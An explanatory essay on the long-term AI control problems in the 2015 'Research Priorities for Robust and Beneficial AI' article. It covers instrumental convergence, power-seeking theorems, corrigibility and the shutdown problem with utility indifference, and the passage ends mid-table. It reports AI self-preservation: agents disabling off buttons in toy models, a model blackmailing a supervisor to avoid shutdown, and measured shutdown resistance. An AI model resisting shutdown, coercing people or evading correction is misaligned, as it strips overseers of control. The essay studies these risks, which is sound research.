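# Long-term control problems in the 2015 research priorities for robust and beneficial AI

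## The 2015 document and where the long-term problems stand in it

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a ten-page article by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark in the winter 2015 issue of AI Magazine, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) publishes. It proposes research to help make artificial intelligence (AI) benefit society and do what people want. The first half covers matters already pressing in 2015, such as lost jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and faulty software. The second half, about three pages, covers problems that would arise if researchers built systems that learn from experience with humanlike breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. These include how to keep such a system open to correction, how to give it human values that nobody can write down in full,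 what anyone could prove about a program that rewrites itself, and how to confine a system that might do harm.

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Dewey was at the time a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. The long-term half of the document relies on technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

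### Four versions of one text

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). On 11 January FLI announced an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). The short letter recommends research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and refers readers to an attached document for examples.

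That attachment, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's draft of January 2015 ("the January draft"), is the oldest of the four versions. It is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the announcement, so the first people to sign presumably saw a slightly earlier text.

The printed version ("the 2015 article") is on pages 105 to 114 of AI Magazine 36(4). The open letter appears in the same issue as a *Letter to the Editor*. A copy of the article appeared on the preprint server arXiv in February 2016 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), with the same title and nearly the same wording. One difference is the number of people who had signed the letter, given as nearly 7,000 in print and over 8,000 in the arXiv copy.

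The remaining version is a much longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* ("the FLI survey"). Its compilers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) copied most of the shorter text word for word and added dozens of specific research questions and material on forecasting. The survey itself is undated, and FLI's web page for it (2016) is dated 25 January 2016, but the text is probably about a year older. Its introduction addresses "potential grantees", and FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), a call for research proposals with a first deadline of 1 March 2015, refers applicants to the survey. However, the web page for the call is dated December 2015, so FLI could have added that reference later.

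### Agents, utility and expected utility

All four versions treat AI as the construction of intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act in an environment. Intelligence here is roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and Russell and colleagues connect it with the notions of rationality in statistics and economics. They assume readers know the economic notion, which starts from a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Because an action seldom has one certain result, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. A rational agent, in this sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

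Suppose the designers of a delivery robot give 10 points to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late parcel and 0 to a lost one. On the short route 70% of parcels arrive on time and 30% get lost. On the long route 60% arrive on time and 40% arrive late.

- Short route: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0
- Long route: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

The robot takes the long route. If the designers had given a late parcel 1 point instead of 4, the long route would score only 6.4, and the robot would take the short one and lose three parcels in ten. The robot predicts and plans equally well in both cases, so the change in points alone changes its choice. Anything the designers left out of the scoring, such as the safety of people on the pavement, does not affect the choice. Many of the long-term problems stem from this dependence on what the designers chose to score.

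Many real programs contain no explicit utility function, so the FLI survey uses a looser notion of preferences to cover them. A very capable system must do well at some task by some measure of performance, so at a high level it can be described as preferring to do well by that measure. The designer need not have intended these preferences, and the program need not represent them anywhere. They may hold only in one context, for a limited time, or with respect to an abstract world such as a chessboard. The survey uses "goals" as another word for preferences in this sense. It warns against picturing goals as a list of targets that the system either hits or misses.

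This description brings a great many systems under the theory, but it is too broad to support a prediction that a system will act on the wider world for the sake of its goal. A chess program, for example, has a preference for winning under this description, but that preference concerns positions on a board, not the computer that runs the program. The prediction requires knowing more about the goal than that the system is good at something.

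### Four headings and their questions

Russell and colleagues use four headings to group the ways a system can fail in "Computer Science Research for Robust AI", which is in the short-term half of the document. They use the same four headings for the long-term problems.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and it answers the question "Did I build the system right?" "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification. Ordinary software of this kind is correct relative to a fixed, known model of the machine. A robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, so it may be more practical to prove that the robot acts correctly given what it knows, and to leave the real environment out of the proof.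 Systems that learn are harder still to verify. Statistical learning theory offers "probably approximately correct" guarantees, but mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even there a meaningful guarantee takes a prohibitive amount of data.

Validity is about a system that meets its formal requirements and still has unwanted behaviour or consequences: "Did I build the right system?"

Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. The 2015 article has no question for this heading, but the FLI survey's table of contents has one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?"

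Control is about keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. The question is, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The short-term examples are vehicles and weapons, and much of the short-term work is designing the handover between automatic driving and a human driver.

### What a proof about an agent leaves open

Russell and colleagues distinguish verification from validity using the form of a verification theorem for an agent, "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ and ψ stand for whatever statements the engineer supplies. An agent can have a flawless proof of this kind and still turn out badly, either because the assumptions are false in the real world or because behaviour that satisfies the requirements is still undesirable.

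A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates both. Suppose its maker has proved that in any home without stairs (φ), the robot covers the whole floor every day (ψ). A customer with a staircase buys one, and on the first morning it falls down the stairs and stops. The assumption φ was false in that home, and the robot violated the requirement ψ. The proof is still correct, because it covered only homes without stairs.

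Suppose the requirement ψ is that no loose object remains on the floor, and the maker's assumption φ is that every loose object is rubbish. If the robot swallows an earring, it satisfies ψ but does damage because φ is false. Russell and colleagues count this as a failure in which the system meets its requirement, and they distinguish it from cases where the requirement "is erroneous in itself".

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes its example of an erroneous requirement from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dirt container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible. It will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again, without end. This maximizes its utility. If each gram collected earns a point and the floor holds 50 grams, cleaning the floor once earns 50 points, while every round of dumping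 and cleaning earns another 50. A more capable robot would only repeat the cycle faster. The paper concludes that the requirement should concern the cleanliness of the floor, not the amount of dirt collected.

That is a better ψ, but nobody has proved it is the right one. A robot that gets points for a clean floor could also earn them by keeping muddy children out of the kitchen. Russell and colleagues hold that one cannot verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" from which to prove that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour. They add that such mistakes occur throughout software verification, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

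If a vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt because of a bad specification, an engineer can notice the problem and change the scoring. This works when the mistake does little harm before anyone notices it and someone can then change the machine. Russell and colleagues expect both conditions to become less certain. Failures of validity could do more harm as systems gain power and autonomy. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, so people may not be able to correct it.

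### Where each long-term problem stands

The table sets out the long-term problems under the headings that they have in the 2015 article.

| Heading | Long-term problem | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Self-modification | What one can prove about a system that changes or improves itself, perhaps many times in succession |
| Validity | Foundations of reasoning | How an agent should decide with limited computing power, when its behaviour correlates with that of other agents, when it is itself part of the world it reasons about, and when it has not worked out what its beliefs imply |
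| Validity | Concept generalisation | Whether a system's learned version of a human concept carries over to radically new contexts |
| Validity | Value learning | How a system could infer or acquire human values where people cannot state them in full |
| Security | Containers | How to confine a system that might do harm in a less controlled environment |
| Control | Corrigibility | How to build a system that does not try to avoid shutdown, new tasks or changes to its decision-making |
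| Control | Resource acquisition | Under what conditions gathering information, safety and freedom of action is the best strategy for a given goal |
| Control | Intelligence explosion | Whether rapid, sustained self-improvement is possible, and how it might turn out |

Two of the headings, security and control, have different meanings in the short-term and long-term halves of the article. Short-term security means keeping intruders out. For the long term, Russell and colleagues add defence against attacks "from within a system", with the AI as the possible attacker. They treat containment as a fallback, saying that containers may be useful "if the problems of validity and control are not solved". Short-term control, in the case of a self-driving car, means arranging to transfer control to a person at the right moment. They suggest only in the long-term half that an AI system has a reason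 to prevent such a transfer.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" commits itself less to the intelligence explosion than to the other entries in the table, and does not argue that one will happen. It quotes a 2008–09 AAAI panel whose members were sceptical overall but thought more research valuable, and then a Stanford study's question about whether such an outcome is possible.

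The four headings overlap because they sort problems by the question an engineer would be asking when they came up, and several questions can raise the same problem. The worry that a sophisticated agent will tamper with its own reward signal appears under validity, as a reason to look for ways of learning values, but it would fit equally well under control. The FLI survey discusses self-modification under verification, in the same words as the article, and again under validity, where it considers whether an AI that improves itself will keep its original goals.

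One long-term problem, the "ontological crisis", has no row in the table. The term appears in neither the 2015 article nor the January draft, but it does appear in the FLI survey, among the questions about keeping goals stable. There, it refers to cases where an agent's preferences depend on a model of the world that turns out not to be fundamental, so the agent must somehow redefine what it prefers. The survey's example is an AI that has a goal about human souls and discovers there are none.

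Russell and colleagues describe the related problem of concept generalisation, in which a system learns a high-level human concept from examples and later has to apply it in circumstances unlike any of them. The concept may fail there even though the system's picture of the world has stayed the same. In an ontological crisis, the picture itself changes, and the terms of the goal may no longer refer to anything. The article touches on this second problem only through a citation. It cites *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a 2014 MIRI report by Nate Soares, on how agents should reason when they are part of their environment. The survey's compilers refer readers to the same report for more on ontological crises.

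## Why a system pursuing a goal might resist correction and gather resources

The control section of the 2015 article relies on the argument that a system has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Russell and colleagues call this avoidance "a natural subgoal" of whatever task the system has.

Such subgoals are instrumental, meaning the agent pursues them because they help with something else. The argument is that a few of them, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with so many different tasks that one can predict them without knowing the task.

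### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system chooses the action that gives its task the best chance of completion.
2. Shutdown, a new task or a changed decision process would lower that chance.
3. Some action open to the system makes such an interruption less likely, and the system's model of the world includes this fact.
4. The action costs the task less than it saves.
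5. Therefore the system takes the action.

The article omits the conditions about the system's model and about cost, but the conclusion follows only if they hold. Suppose a delivery robot has a 90% chance of finishing its round if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20% chance that the operator will switch it off for the day. The robot can reduce the chance of being switched off to 5% by keeping to streets where the operator seldom goes.

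- Usual streets: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72
- Streets away from the operator: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The robot therefore avoids the operator. But if the detour is so long that an uninterrupted round succeeds only 70% of the time, its chance of success when avoiding the operator is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so it stays on its usual streets. A system whose model contains no operator or off switch, such as an ordinary chess program, cannot make this comparison.

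The same calculation applies when the operator wants to change the robot's task. If the new task is to sweep the yard, the robot evaluates the change by its current scoring, which gives a swept yard no value.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergence thesis

Russell and colleagues cite two writers for the argument, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improvement leads systems towards maximising expected utility, and that these systems will show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

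Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot that gets utility only from winning games against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) points out that the robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it will act to prevent that. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play both chess and checkers, since it would then play less chess. However, a system may accept a change that preserves part of its original goal if it expects to be shut down otherwise.

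Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reaches similar conclusions without the premise about self-improvement. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He concludes that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future would, under fairly wide conditions, care about its survival "instrumentally to some degree", which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's about the chess robot. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might hold back. He notes that nobody would describe most people's good reasons for filing a tax return as a drive.

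The two also differ on what an agent would protect. Bostrom considers preserving final goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as another copy keeps the same goal. Omohundro expects each copy to still protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment. If Bostrom is right, an operator might easily shut down one running copy but still meet resistance when trying to correct the goal.

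### Resources, stabilization and open options

The same argument applies to acquiring resources. Most goals take some computing power, energy, money or material, and having more of these usually allows a better result. An agent seeking the best result therefore has a reason to acquire more, unless the effort outweighs the benefit. Omohundro's chess robot could play better with faster computers, chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

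Bostrom argues that even a machine without rivals or social ambitions could have reason to gather resources beyond a modest level, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it has a use for and make them easy to collect. A single self-copying space probe could in time harvest a large part of the observable universe, and the agent would only have to build and launch that first probe. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use these resources for better calculations or stronger defences. Bostrom allows that agents without such technology, which included every system in existence when he wrote, may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort. An agent that starts late may also find that competitors have taken everything within reach.

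Russell and colleagues focus less on outer space and more on "fungible" resources, which serve many purposes. Their examples are information about the environment, safety from disruption and freedom of action. Safety from disruption is hard to separate from avoiding shutdown, so the subgoals of gathering resources and avoiding shutdown overlap in the article.

Russell and colleagues also place resource acquisition within a more general category, "stabilization", a term from a 1995 paper by Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass. It covers all cases in which, through the agent's own actions, "the environment comes to be better fitted to the agent as time goes on". A cook who always puts the knives back in the same drawer is stabilizing the kitchen. A warehouse robot that pushes shelves aside to widen its lanes is also stabilizing its environment, but it may make the warehouse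 harder for the people who work there to use. They call for research on when "radical stabilization" would be a system's best strategy, or one it is likely to select.

The main argument is that having a task gives a system reason to avoid constraints. Russell and colleagues add a converse point in parentheses, that seeking unconstrained situations is "sometimes a useful heuristic", and cite a 2013 paper by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer. For example, a chess player who has not yet found a plan often does well to keep the pieces mobile, because mobile pieces suit many possible plans. A system that follows this heuristic would keep its options open without having worked out what they are for.

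### Goals of limited scope

As a possible remedy, Russell and colleagues suggest research on giving systems "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope in some way. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* specifies that the limit applies to the consequences of the system's actions and plans.

That condition is stricter than it may seem, because an agent can pursue even a small goal without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it runs a test, then another, and acquires resources for more. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of success at first, 99.9% after one test and 99.99% after two. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep testing as long as testing has no downside and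 no other action has higher expected utility.

If the designers deduct 0.005 for each test, the agent has reason to stop after the first, which adds 0.009, because the second adds only 0.0009. But the designers would then need deductions for everything the agent might use up or disturb, so they would again face the problem of writing a complete specification.

### Discounting the future

Another topic on the article's list is how "large temporal discount rates" affect resource acquisition. An agent that discounts gives a payoff less weight the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a payoff one step away counts for 90% of its face value, and a payoff two steps away counts for 81%. A large discount rate means a low discount factor.

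Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 if it completes a task now, or 2 if it first spends five steps gathering resources. With a discount factor γ, the later reward has a present value of 2γ⁵. Gathering resources first is better only if 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, so γ must be greater than the fifth root of one half, about 0.87.

| Discount factor per step | Present value of 2 after five steps | Better choice |
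|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.55 | Gather resources first |
| 0.90 | 1.18 | Gather resources first |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | Complete the task now |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | Complete the task now |

Steeper discounting also weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown. If an agent earns 1 point per step and expects to be off from the fifth step onwards, the points it would lose are worth γ⁵/(1 − γ) now, where γ is the discount factor. That is 5.9 points when γ is 0.9 and 0.06 when γ is 0.5. The survey therefore lists steep discounting as a possible way to control the incentives of an untrusted AI.

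This has limits. The threshold of 0.87 applies when waiting only doubles the payoff. If waiting multiplied it by ten, the threshold would be 0.63, and if by a thousand, 0.25. An agent with a factor of 0.5 would still lose as much from shutdown at the very next step as it gets in the present step. Such an agent would also be bad at any work whose benefits come late.

Bostrom notes that discounting also doesn't end expansion at some distant date. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 per step could use 1 unit to launch a probe at step 100 and get 5 units back at step 105. At step 100, the return is worth 5 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.64 units, so the agent launches the probe. At step 0, both the unit used and the return are worth almost nothing, but discounting has reduced both by the same factor of 0.8¹⁰⁰, so the return is still worth more.

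### What Turner and colleagues proved

The argument so far rests on examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised and published in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues presented what they call the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies. They were partly responding to the suggestion, for which they cite Yann LeCun and others, that the worry comes from treating machines like people.

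The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to another state with some fixed probability. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure an agent's power in a given state by averaging the best score it could get from there across many randomly drawn reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies and scaling the result. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of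 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make most reward functions favour keeping options open. Such symmetries occur in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. One example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and each is a different goal. Two give the ghost the highest value and the other four give it to a piece of fruit, so two thirds of the goals require him to stay alive.

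The word "most" in the theorem refers to a count of reward functions. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, form all its variants by swapping which states get which rewards, and count how many favour each action, giving every variant the same weight. Designers do not choose goals this way, and a different weighting can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues note that if the only reward function under consideration is one that rewards the dead end, the dead end has the most power. So the theorem shows that goals which favour shutdown are a minority of the possible goals, but it does not show how often a developer's methods would produce one.

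### Do the results apply to trained systems?

The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments, but real systems are not optimal, and training may not even give them the goal of getting reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept both points in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They note that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the trained network will try to get reward in new situations.

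They reply by replacing optimality with a weaker condition, "retargetability". A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost corresponds to two separate settings that send him to the fruit, then at least twice as many settings send him to the fruit as to the ghost. A procedure that picks the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

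This extends the result to many procedures, but it also broadens the meaning of "seeking power". In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure chooses among the three endings at random. It gets fruit two times in three because two of the three endings are fruit, and nobody would say that it resists shutdown. Their speculation about trained systems that take power from people therefore needs evidence about training in addition to the counting argument.

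Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to supply part of this in 2023. (Kramar had also helped draft the first version of the 2015 text.) They considered an agent that has learned a reward function consistent with its training and meets a new situation in which it can shut itself down. Any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state to which the agent can always return. After the swap, shutdown is no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. Many such states allow many swaps, so if every reward function that fits the training is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

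In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about stealing in general. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features that carry over to new cases, so a system with experience of honouring requests to stop would probably honour a new one. He grants that systems do not always perform well in unfamiliar situations, and that training may include too few examples of shutdown requests. How far a particular training process generalises is still disputed, and only experiments can answer that question.

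*The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 preprint, goes further and describes power-seeking as "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". The settings it lists are optimal policies, learned goals under assumptions about training, and agents in small grid worlds. It also repeats the caution against inferring how trained systems behave from how optimal ones do.

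### Thorstad's objection to the argument itself

Thorstad also questions the informal argument, because the step from "survival helps with this goal" to "the agent will try to survive" assumes that the agent has no other goals that weigh against it. In an example from Scientific American, a robot with "the sole directive of fetching coffee" has an incentive to disable its off switch, but the example depends on the word "sole". Suppose the delivery robot's designers deduct 0.2 for avoiding the operator. Avoiding the operator then scores 0.855 − 0.2 = 0.655, less than the 0.72 for the usual streets, so the robot stays where the operator can reach it. A request to stop may also give the agent evidence that carrying on would do harm.

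Omohundro could accept much of this. He claims only that the drives appear unless someone counteracts them, and he recommends adding "prosocial terms" to the utility function. The disagreement is over how hard that is. Bostrom's separate "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone will not supply these terms. Designers have to add them, and even a well-chosen deduction fails if the goal is worth enough. If finishing the round were worth 10 points instead of 1, the robot would score 8.35 for keeping away and 7.2 for staying, so it would avoid the operator again.

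Thorstad also objects to the claim that people could not easily shut down an AI whose actions would otherwise destroy humanity's future. An argument that agents avoid shutdown in many situations does not establish that they would do so in this one, because an existential catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad cites other philosophers who have criticised the argument, including J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin. Thorstad's objection seems right, but it has little bearing on the 2015 article. Russell and colleagues say in this passage that the subgoal "could become problematic" for people who want to change or deactivate a system, which can be true without a catastrophe.

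### Shutdown tests

The topics Russell and colleagues proposed included experimental work on simple systems that display these subgoals. Thorstad describes one such setting, from work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), in which an agent moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In his example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press it, even though they aren't rewarded for staying on, because the extra steps let them collect both coins.

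In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its large language model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is evidence that a current model can act against shutdown in at least one invented situation, but it does not show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

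Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) measured how often models resist shutdown, in what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Newer models have since replaced all three, which date from 2025.

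The rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction, to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Resistance fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how much a difference between 0% and 2% means.

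Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, since the models were told to finish a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also argues that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the problem. That is fair for the runs in which models were instructed to comply, but without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time. None of the tasks could have caused significant harm, and he warns against generalizing from a single task.

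The initial results have at least two possible explanations. The model may have pursued its task and avoided whatever would interrupt it, which is the mechanism in the 2015 article, or it may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the more prominent one. Either would produce high resistance when the prompt mentions only the task. Resistance fell sharply when the wording changed, which fits the second explanation better, although a model that treats every instruction as part of its task would behave the same way.

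Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the second explanation in 2025. They expanded the stronger shutdown instructions to explain that the models should shut themselves down by continuing to request the next problem. Resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that message should have increased their resistance.

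## Corrigibility, or how to build a system that accepts correction

Russell and colleagues call a system corrigible if it does not try to avoid shutdown, a new task or a change to its decision-making. They thought that research on such systems "appears tractable and useful", and that it might be possible to design utility functions with this property. The word and the suggestion come from *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). Three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote it for an AAAI workshop in Austin in January 2015. The paper was public by 18 October 2014, the date of MIRI's blog post announcing it, *New paper* (2014).

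### What corrigibility requires

The article's definition covers only resistance. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they set four conditions as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage.
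4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

If the wire to a delivery robot's off switch comes loose and the robot carries on with its round, it has not resisted correction, so it is corrigible by the article's definition. Soares and colleagues would also want it to fix the wire or tell someone.

Corrigibility is different from obedience. An obedient robot carries out its orders, but it may choose what it reports so that nobody orders it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The four conditions concern correction, not tasks in general, so a robot that refuses to deliver a suspicious parcel could still meet them, provided it lets its operators switch it off and reprogram it.

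Indifference to shutdown is weaker than corrigibility, because a robot that has no preference about whether it keeps running has no reason to mend the wire. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, deliberately aims for something narrower than corrigibility. He calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and leaves out the requirements about repairs, modification and successors. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero meets this definition, but presumably only because, like the chess program mentioned earlier, it has no information about an off switch.

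Good values would also make an agent shutdownable, since an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted it to. Thornley accepts this but doubts that developers can reliably produce such agents, so he looks for a way to keep the off switch working if they fail. Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper, that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, and that an agent can do good without being corrigible. A medical robot that ignored its off switch and went on treating patients well would be doing good without being corrigible.

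Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction in the first place. They reject the more obvious approach of deducting points for deceiving people or blocking the off switch. If an agent has something to gain by misleading its programmers, a penalty for "deception" gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that fall outside the designers' definition of the word. Soares and colleagues think that running such a search is already a mistake, even if the designers expect it to find nothing. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

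### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study this question in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction, simple enough to analyse. They do not expect real machines to have such a button.

The model has two utility functions. Uₙ scores normal work. It is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. Uₛ scores shutdown, giving a higher number if the agent stops after a press than if it carries on. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

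1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

The simplest combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. The programmers have a 0.3 chance of pressing the button. The agent can disable the button but loses 1 unit of utility by doing so.

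- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button. The designers might try to prevent this by giving shutdown a higher score, say 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, but a guaranteed press is worth 20, so the agent has reason to get someone to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will give up some of its score to make a press less likely if the score for shutdown is low enough, or more likely if it is high enough. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press it.

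A score of exactly 10 works in this example because leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9. But this balance lasts only while the task is worth 10. If the agent learns that finishing is now worth 50, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38 and disabling it is worth 49. If the value of finishing falls to 2, the agent does better by getting itself shut down.

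### Armstrong's utility indifference

Armstrong's technique, called utility indifference, replaces the fixed score with one that changes along with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, an agent that takes action a in the first step receives:

- Uₙ, if nobody presses the button
- Uₛ + f(a), if somebody presses it

The compensating term is

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

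Here E[Uₙ | no press; a] is the score for normal work that the agent expects after action a, given that nobody presses the button. E[Uₛ | press; a] is the shutdown score it expects after a, given that somebody does. The term adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the score it expects from the shutdown itself, so the two outcomes have the same expected value.

In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10 if the agent leaves the button alone.

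- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent now leaves the button alone. If finishing becomes worth 50, the comparison is 50 to 49, so the agent still leaves it alone. It also shuts down after a press. Its earlier action has by then fixed the compensation, f, so it can raise its score only by doing what Uₛ rewards.

### Why the fix is fragile

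With the compensation in place, every first action a is worth exactly E[Uₙ | no press; a], however likely a press is. The agent therefore chooses as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. This removes its reason to disable the button, but also any reason to keep it working.

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but the extra programming would reduce its utility by 0.1. Suppose also that Uₛ is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

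| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Uₙ if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Uₛ if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.9 | 10 |

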